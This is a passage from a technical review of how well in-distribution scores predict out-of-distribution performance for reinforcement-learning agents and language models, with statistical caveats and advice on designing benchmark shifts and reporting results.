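On the planning track, the public and hidden rankings were largely the same, although scores fell by 11.3 points on average. The average hardly fell on the execution track, but the public ranking there did not predict the hidden one. The 95% interval for the execution track's correlation, from −0.64 to 0.45, still includes moderate positive values.

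Noise could explain much of the execution result. Each phase had only 11 scenarios. At a success rate of 54%, one team's score has a standard error of about 15 points if the scenarios are independent. If the teams' true success rates had a standard deviation of 10 points, the expected correlation between phases would be only 0.31, even if each team's true rate were the same in both. The noise is smaller if some scenarios are easy or hard for every team.

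All teams also had to use the same language model, LLaMA-3-70B, and execution teams could change only the code that carries out a fixed plan. The correlation therefore reflects differences in the engineering around one model and cannot help anyone choose between models.

The team with the highest public execution score solved eight of the 11 public scenarios but only five of the hidden ones, while two other teams solved five public scenarios and seven hidden ones. The first team still won the competition because public scores counted twice as much as hidden scores.

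Noise also affects the requirement in *Beyond Static Leaderboards* that rho fall below 0.85. If both scores had a reliability of 0.8, rho would be about 0.8 even if the true order never changed, so noise alone would meet the requirement. Another condition compares the top ten agents under the usual ranking and a new one. The number of agents on both lists, divided by the number on at least one, must be below 0.85. Replacing one agent meets this condition, since it gives 9/11, or about 0.82.

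The new ranking would use the following score for each agent:

score = α · (mean result) − β · (variation in rank across the three tests) − γ · (spread of results between scenarios)

The weights α, β and γ have not yet been chosen. The second term penalises unstable ranks rather than low ones, so it does not penalise an agent that always comes last. The weight on the mean result must therefore be large enough to keep such agents at the bottom of the ranking.

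Patel and colleagues also cite rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.85 between pairs of six agent benchmarks, reported in *General Agent Evaluation* (Bandel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026). That paper concluded that current agent designs suit particular kinds of task and do not generalise robustly. Six benchmarks form 15 pairs, and the lowest and highest of 15 estimates would differ by chance even if all the true correlations were equal. The range still suggests that a ranking on one agent benchmark may be a poor guide to the ranking on another.

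### What counts as in distribution

For a simulated walker, the training distribution is whatever the simulator generates. A language model is trained first on a vast collection of text, which its developer often does not disclose, and then by reinforcement learning. A problem that is new in reinforcement learning can therefore still resemble text from the first stage. In the distance test, for instance, the problems farthest from the specialist's 2,000 training problems were not necessarily far from Qwen2.5's pretraining text.

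Models also differ in how well their training prepared them for a particular type of test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) distinguishes this preparation from training on leaked test questions. Preparing a model for multiple-choice questions is legitimate, but it can make a weaker model score higher than a stronger one that has had less of this training.

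One remedy is to give every model the same preparation. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned 61 models on each of 24 benchmarks before testing them on it. This raised the average Kendall's tau between benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, the chance that two benchmarks agree on which of two models is better therefore rose from 76% to 88%.

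Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, achieved a similar effect with reinforcement learning. They trained each model on one problem with a known answer, then on the benchmark's questions without their answers, rewarding responses that agreed with the model's most common answer. The rank correlation (rho) between two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, rose from 0.58 to 0.91.

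This preparation also removed most of the apparent benefit of earlier training. In published results, fine-tuned versions of a 7B Qwen mathematics model scored 27 points higher than the original on average. This gap almost disappeared when every model had the same preparation, although a version trained on the outputs of a stronger model kept an advantage.

Both studies rank models after further training, much as the traffic study ranked algorithms after retraining them at each intersection. The new ranking is useful for choosing a model to fine-tune for a particular task. Someone who will use a model unchanged needs the original scores, because the model's lack of practice with the task will affect its performance.

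### Models with common ancestors

Many language models are built from the same pretrained model, so they are likely to share some of its strengths and weaknesses. Chen and colleagues' main experiments all start from Qwen2.5, and the 61 models in the study by Zhang and colleagues come from six families. A rho of 0.8 would have a 95% interval of 0.67 to 0.88 if it came from 61 independent models, and −0.20 to 0.98 if it came from six. The right interval for related models lies between these two, and resampling whole families is one way to estimate it.

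Resampling by family requires knowing how the models are related. PhyloLM, a 2024 method, infers this from their outputs. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared PhyloLM with a second measure of how differently two models generate text. Across pairs drawn from 30 models, those that differed more on the second measure tended to have less correlated failures, with a partial correlation of −0.27 controlling for PhyloLM distance. Inferred ancestry therefore does not capture all the dependence between models, and resampling by family may still give confidence intervals that are too narrow.

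### General ability

Larger or better-trained models tend to score higher on almost every test. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a single factor explained 86% of the variance in scores once all the models had the same preparation. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and models that differ so widely in ability rank in a similar order on almost any two tests.

To see whether two OOD tests have anything else in common, a researcher can remove the part of each score that ID accuracy predicts and correlate what is left. The remainder is a form of effective robustness. If r₁₂ is the correlation between the two OOD scores, and r₁ and r₂ are their correlations with ID accuracy, the partial correlation is

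r_partial = (r₁₂ − r₁r₂) / √( (1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²) )

Suppose two out-of-distribution scores each correlate at 0.9 with in-distribution accuracy. If they correlate at 0.81 with each other, their partial correlation controlling for in-distribution accuracy is 0, so general ability explains the whole relation. If they correlate at 0.75, which still looks strong, the partial correlation is −0.32.

*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to models that learned by SFT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Checkpoints from each training run were tested on seven OOD datasets. The partial correlations showed no stable pattern, and the same two datasets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another. A 30-billion-parameter OPT model scored 86.0% on one OOD dataset and 49.7%, no better than guessing,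 on another. After accounting for ID accuracy, a good result on one OOD dataset was therefore weak evidence about the result on another.

### Before and after reinforcement learning

In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's accuracy before reinforcement learning predicts its accuracy afterwards. They trained hundreds of models by SFT and then GRPO, using over a million GPU hours. Like a correlation between ID and OOD accuracy, this comparison can help in deciding which models to train further, but it does not test OOD accuracy because they measured both scores on the same seven mathematics benchmarks.

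The obvious predictor is accuracy with one attempt per problem. Kang and colleagues compared it with two alternatives and, in some experiments, with an average of the two. The first, Pass@64, is the chance of at least one correct answer in 64 attempts. The second is the model's loss on held-out examples, which measures how poorly it predicts worked solutions it has not trained on. When only the amount and repetition of data varied, predictions from this loss had a rho of 0.94 with accuracy after reinforcement learning for Llama3-8B and 0.90 for Mistral-NeMo-12B. Losses are not fairly comparable between models trained on different datasets, so the table shows only the two accuracy measures.

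| What varied in the SFT stage | Model | One attempt | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount and repetition of data | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Amount and repetition of data | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | 0.98 |

GRPO can reinforce a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces one. A model that solves a problem in 5% of its attempts has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. Pass@64 therefore identifies problems on which further training has correct answers to reinforce. *Mirage or Method?* also found that a model's initial Pass@k on a task determines whether some surprising results hold, such as that training on one example can work as well as training on a whole dataset.

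The table omits a third model, Qwen3-4B. Its accuracy after reinforcement learning was almost the same whatever SFT it had received, and Kang and colleagues present those runs only as examples. This range restriction would probably make even a good predictor look weak, so the values in the table apply to models whose final accuracy depends on the choice of SFT.

Kang and colleagues' models would also suit a test of robustness, because they differ in known ways and include many versions of the same starting model. Scoring them on problems increasingly unlike their training data would show whether the reversal in Chen and colleagues' distance test also occurs when many models are ranked.

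## Choosing shifts and agents when building a benchmark

In the cases so far, the correlation between ID and OOD return depended heavily on which shifts and agents the researchers chose. A benchmark's designer makes that choice for everyone who later uses the benchmark. Several studies show how that choice can go wrong, and some have enough data in their tables to test possible remedies.

### Five parts that can change

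Wibowo and colleagues start from one step of interaction. The environment is in state s, the agent receives observation o and takes action a, and the environment moves to state s′ and gives reward r. The joint probability of these five is

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

A separate mechanism produces each factor, and a shift is a change in at least one mechanism. (The factor p(s) matters only at the start of an episode, because the dynamics produce later states.) If obstacles always move one cell per step, replacing that rule with random moves is a shift, but their movement under the original rule is not, even though the agent keeps seeing them in new places.

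Some shifts don't show up in the observations, so a designer who only compares observations would miss them. Suppose an agent with an accurate camera starts 70% of its episodes on the left. The shift lowers that share to 30% and also mirrors the camera image. The agent still sees "left" in 70% of episodes, although both the distribution of starting states and the observation mechanism have changed.

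Wibowo and colleagues changed each part separately in a 30 × 30 grid with ten obstacles and one target. They trained DQN, PPO and A2C for 250 episodes, made the change, and continued training for 150 more. The table gives average success rates over five runs. The last column, calculated from these rates, compares the ranking of the algorithms before and after the change.

| Part changed | Change | DQN | A2C | PPO | rho |
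|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before the shift) | | 95.8% | 81.3% | 73.3% | |
| Starting state | Start on the right, not at the bottom | 55.3% | 72.4% | 59.3% | −0.5 |
| Observation | View displaced by one cell | 44.0% | 55.6% | 75.6% | −1 |
| Policy execution | Action scores rounded | 86.7% | 82.0% | 80.7% | 1 |
| Dynamics | Obstacles move | 80.4% | 58.5% | 45.8% | 1 |
| Reward | Smaller rewards, costlier moves | 74.7% | 62.6% | 67.9% | 0.5 |

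With three agents, unrelated rankings would give a rho of 1 or −1 a third of the time, so these values are only an illustration. The agents also kept learning after the change, so the rates partly measure relearning and are not OOD returns. The only measurement taken before any relearning is the change in success rate after the first shifted episode. That rate is a moving average over 50 episodes, so one episode can move it by at most 2 percentage points, which is too little to rank the algorithms.

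Stronger evidence comes from agents tested without retraining. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed results from RL-ViGen, a 2023 benchmark for agents that act from images. On its robot-hand tasks, two methods, PIE-G and SGQN, had success rates of 86% and 89% in training. Under large colour changes, PIE-G succeeded 60% of the time and SGQN 32%. When the camera moved a long way, SGQN succeeded 51% of the time and PIE-G 16%. Wibowo and colleagues conclude that robustness to one shift does not establish robustness to others, and that any claim of robustness should name the parts and changes tested.

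### Finding redundant tests

A designer who has scored the same agents under several shifts can compute rho for every pair of shifts. If two tests rank the agents almost identically, one of them adds little to the ranking. In RL-ViGen's driving tasks, for example, agents trained with seven methods on simulated highways then drove, without retraining, under three levels of change in weather and lighting, and on unfamiliar roads with roundabouts and tunnels. The correlations below are calculated from the returns that Wibowo and colleagues list.

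| | Mild weather | Medium weather | Hard weather | New roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.25 | −0.14 |
| Mild weather | | 0.82 | 0.32 | −0.04 |
| Medium weather | | | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Hard weather | | | | 0.90 |

The methods rank almost the same in mild weather as in training. Their rankings in hard weather and on new roads are also almost identical to each other, although most designers would probably consider these different tests. A designer could not have predicted this from the taxonomy, because it classes all four tests as changes to the starting state. The taxonomy helps a designer notice parts that no test covers, but finding redundant tests requires the correlations.

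These values are rough. With only seven methods, the interval for the correlation of 0.90 runs from about 0.30 to 0.99. Wibowo and colleagues read the training returns off published curves, and three of those returns are within half a point of each other. Every method lost at least 58% of its return on the new roads, so the rankings in that column compare agents that mostly failed.

The designer should compare each correlation with the ceiling set by the reliabilities of the two scores. Two shifts that correlate at 0.55 are nearly redundant if both scores have a reliability of 0.6, because the ceiling is then 0.60. If both reliabilities are 0.95, the same correlation means that the shifts measure different things. A designer who ignores the ceiling and keeps the least correlated shifts will tend to keep those with the noisiest scores. The designer should also check the choice of shifts on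 agents that were not used to make it.

Redundant tests also distort an average score. Suppose a suite averages four standardised tests, three of which correlate at 0.9 with each other and at 0 with the fourth. The average then correlates at 0.91 with each of the three but only 0.33 with the fourth. If the three tests were versions of bad weather and the fourth was sensor failure, the ranking would depend mostly on how agents handle bad weather, and sensor failure would have little effect.

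Dropping a redundant test loses information about the level of return. For example, the best method in hard weather earned 45 there but only 13 on the new roads. Correlations between single shifts also don't show the effect of several shifts at once. Chen and colleagues tested the strongest online and offline robust algorithms from their comparison on two tasks, combining several shifts in each. Both algorithms fell below half of their normal score and did worse than under any of the shifts alone, so a suite should include at least one combined shift.

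### Near and far shifts

*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) uses three versions of each of six control tasks. The default version (D) has fixed physics. The random version (R) draws new physical settings for each episode from a range around the default, and the extreme version (E) draws them from ranges on either side of R's. The pendulum's length, for example, is 1 in D, 0.75 to 1.25 in R, and either 0.5 to 0.75 or 1.25 to 1.5 in E. Training on each version and testing on each gives nine train-test pairs, and the summary scores use five of them.

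| | Test on D | Test on R | Test on E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on D | Default | Extrapolation | Extrapolation |
| Train on R | | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
| Train on E | | | |

Interpolation is ID performance on a varied set of environments. Extrapolation is the geometric mean of three success rates, so a single zero makes the score zero. The extrapolation score also mixes agents trained on D with agents trained on R. Keeping these two groups separate is better for a rank correlation between ID and OOD return, with DD compared with DR and DE, and RR compared with RE.

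The main result was that plain A2C and PPO generalised better overall than EPOpt and RL², two specialised schemes built on them. EPOpt concentrates training on the episodes with the lowest returns, and RL² gives the agent a memory that should let it adapt to its current environment. But many of the specialised agents never learned the default task. EPOpt with A2C succeeded in less than 10% of default episodes, so its low extrapolation score is little evidence of poor generalisation. Only four of the ten combinations of algorithm and network succeeded in more than half of default episodes.

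| Method | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPOpt with PPO, simple network | 85.4% | 85.2% | 59.3% |
| A2C, recurrent network | 81.3% | 72.2% | 60.8% |
| PPO, simple network | 78.2% | 70.6% | 48.4% |
| A2C, simple network | 78.1% | 76.6% | 63.7% |

Over all ten combinations, rho between default and extrapolation scores is 0.90, but over these four it is −0.40. A designer who includes methods that failed to train could conclude that the default score predicts robustness well, while a user choosing among working methods would get no help from it. (The result about specialised schemes is also dated, since robust methods led standard ones on average in the 2026 comparison by Chen and colleagues.)

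Larger shifts do not always make a task harder. On a task where a car must climb a hill, PPO scored 84% on interpolation and 90% on extrapolation. Packer and colleagues found that much of the extreme range gave the car a strong push, which made the climb easier. The same scheme barely affected A2C on pole balancing, where it scored 94% on extrapolation. PPO on the one-legged hopper, however, fell from 86% on the default to 10%. Designers should therefore plot return against each physical setting before labelling a shift "near" or "far".

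### Varying one property of the agents at a time

A programmatic policy is a short program with rules such as "if the car in front is too close, reverse". Several influential papers reported that such policies generalise better than neural networks. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) repeated three of the comparisons and found that the networks had differed from the programs in other ways too.

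In the racing simulator TORCS, the original networks drove faster than the programs on the training track and crashed on unfamiliar ones. Both kinds of driver had the same reward:

reward = β·v·cos θ − |v·sin θ| − v·|d|

Here v is the car's speed, θ its angle to the track, d its distance from the centre line, and β is 1. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the networks crashed because they had learned to drive too fast, so they reduced the reward for speed by lowering β to 0.5.

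| Driver | Training track | New track 1 | New track 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 1:01 | 1:40 | 1:51 |
| Network, β = 1 | 0:54 | Crashed | Crashed |
| Network, β = 0.5 | 1:17 | 1:48 (76% finished) | 1:54 (69% finished) |

The slower networks usually finished. However, the percentages cover only the 13 of 30 training runs that had learned to complete the training track, so the new reward improved generalisation but made learning unreliable.

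In the grid world Karel, the programs could sense only nearby cells, while one of the original networks saw the whole grid. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the local view and its own last action. Trained on grids of at most 12 × 12, it solved four of five tasks perfectly on a 100 × 100 grid, while the programs solved two. On the maze task, all four methods compared had perfect training scores, so rho is undefined. On the large maze, two scored 1.00 and the others scored 0.00 and 0.04. One of the two that failed, a recurrent network, also had the local view, so limiting what the agent sees was not enough by itself for generalization.

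In the third task, a car has to leave a parking space that is tighter in testing than in training. Programs succeeded in 26% of training cases and 16% of test cases, while networks succeeded in 86% and 18%. The programs have the smaller gap but the networks have the slightly higher test score, so which does better depends on the measure. Two of 30 programs solved every test case and none of 15 networks did, but this difference could be chance. If each network also had a 1-in-15 chance of solving every test case, there would still be a 36% chance that none of the 15 did.

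The 2026 version of the study, *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, explains these results with two conditions. The type of policy must be able to express a solution that generalises, and training must be able to find it. In these tasks both types of policy could express such a solution, but the networks' original training did not find one.

The agents in a benchmark should therefore not differ in several ways at once. A correlation over the original TORCS drivers would have been negative, because the drivers that were fastest in training crashed out of distribution, and readers could easily have blamed neural networks for an effect of speed. Crossing two types of policy with two rewards and two kinds of observation gives eight groups of agents. The designer can then compute rho within each group and see which property changes the order between groups.

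The benchmark that Rajabpour and colleagues propose instead has a similar problem. In a sparse maze, a generated program scored 1.00 at both the training size and a much larger size, while a recurrent network scored 0.09 and 0.11. The network had failed to learn the training task, so the test shows a difference in learning rather than in generalisation. The program also used breadth-first search, which assumes the agent can jump between distant cells. If the network could move only one cell at a time, the comparison was also not controlled.

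### A reference for OOD return

An OOD return of 40 is hard to judge without knowing what return was achievable, and an agent trained in the test environment can be too weak a reference. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) made 60 variants of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout by adding noise to the probabilities with which the game moves from one state to the next. In several variants, agents trained without the noise beat agents trained with it when both were tested with the noise. The main experiments averaged results over 500 agents that used simple table-based learning, and the researchers report consistent results for DQN.

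No agent can beat the best possible policy for the noisy game, so the agents trained on that game must have fallen short of it, and their return is only a lower bound on what is achievable. Bono and colleagues link the effect to exploration. Noise-free training did as well or better when both kinds of training led agents to try mostly the same actions in the same situations, and worse when the actions differed a lot. They also report a Spearman correlation of 0.43 for Pac-Man between the difference in exploration and the advantage of noise-free training. As defined, a positive correlation would mean that the advantage grows as exploration differs more, which contradicts their finding, so the sign is probably a misprint.

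Training on varied environments can also help. Packer and colleagues found that agents trained on the random version of an environment sometimes did better on the default version than agents trained on the default version itself. Neither kind of training reliably provides a reference.

Dividing every agent's return by the same positive reference doesn't affect rho within one shift, but it can change an average over shifts. Suppose the reference is 100 for shift 1, and an agent trained on shift 2 earns 40 there, but a better-trained one would earn 80.

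| Agent | Return, shift 1 | Return, shift 2 | Average ratio with 40 | Average ratio with 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 30 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| B | 60 | 42 | 0.83 | 0.56 |

B wins with the weak reference, partly because its ratio on shift 2 is above 1, but A wins with the better one. It is safer to set the reference to the highest return that any known agent has earned under the shift, however that agent was trained, and to publish that number and keep it fixed. Packer and colleagues avoided the problem by counting how often agents reached a stated goal, such as walking 20 metres.

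### Return over time

A single OOD average also hides whether an agent recovers or keeps getting worse. If the experimenter controls when the shift begins, Fujimoto and colleagues recommend running each trained agent twice with the same random seeds. One copy meets the shift halfway through and the other never does. The effect of the shift is

(shifted copy after − before) − (unshifted copy after − before)

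Using the same seeds makes sense here because luck that affects both copies cancels out. The rank correlation still needs a separate set of ID episodes with different seeds.

Fujimoto and colleagues compared A2C and PPO agents on Atari games, with images altered to mislead them. Under continuous attacks, PPO generally did no better than A2C. When attacks came at random, PPO's forecast return was higher, although the 99% prediction intervals overlapped in every game except Pong. The agents' ranking therefore depended partly on whether they had a chance to recover between attacks.

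Their protocol ranks algorithms by the total effect of the shift, which has the same weakness as the generalisation gap. PPO scored higher than A2C in every game without attacks, so its score could fall further. Ranking agents by their actual return in each period avoids this, and lets researchers compute rho with ID return separately for the period just after the shift and for later periods.

### What to report

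For each shift, a benchmark paper should give:

- a scatter plot of ID against OOD return for each task, with the type of each agent marked;
- the rank correlation for each task, with its interval, the number of agents and the number tied at the maximum;
- the reliability of both scores and the number of episodes behind them;
- the returns themselves, and the loss compared with unshifted copies of the same agents;
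- the parts of the interaction, strengths and combinations of shifts that nobody tested.

The last item is the easiest to leave out. None of the 11 studies that Wibowo and colleagues chose to illustrate their taxonomy tested a change in the observation mechanism or in policy execution. The selection was not systematic, but before relying on the method in any one of those papers with a faulty camera, a reader would need to know that the study had not tested such changes.

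### Cost and training to the test

Testing agents on another shift takes much less computation than training enough agents. Packer and colleagues trained 16,470 agents and tested each on three versions, for a total of 49,410 experiments. Most agents trained for 15,000 episodes and were tested for 1,000 on each version, so another shift would have added about 6% to the total number of episodes. Their search over training settings produced thousands of agents, but the summary tables include only the best settings. Publishing ID and OOD scores for all the trained agents would provide a large population with little extra computation, although many of those agents would be badly tuned.

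A more serious objection is that developers can train on any shift that a benchmark publishes. If an agent trains on the extreme version of a task, its return on that version is an in-distribution return. Such training is sometimes reasonable, and developers should train a robot with heavy loads if it will have to carry them. But the score then no longer indicates how the agent would cope with a change that its developers had not anticipated, and a high correlation with in-distribution return may only mean that the agents trained on the test conditions.

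Keeping the shifts secret would prevent this, but outsiders could not check them for mistakes. For example, a reader of the *ARCUS-H* announcement pointed out that inverting the reward cannot affect a trained agent. One compromise is to publish the code that generates the shifts, keep the values used for scoring secret, and replace those values regularly. Developers could still train on the whole range the code can produce, so the designer would also need to keep at least one kind of shift secret until scoring is over, then publish it.
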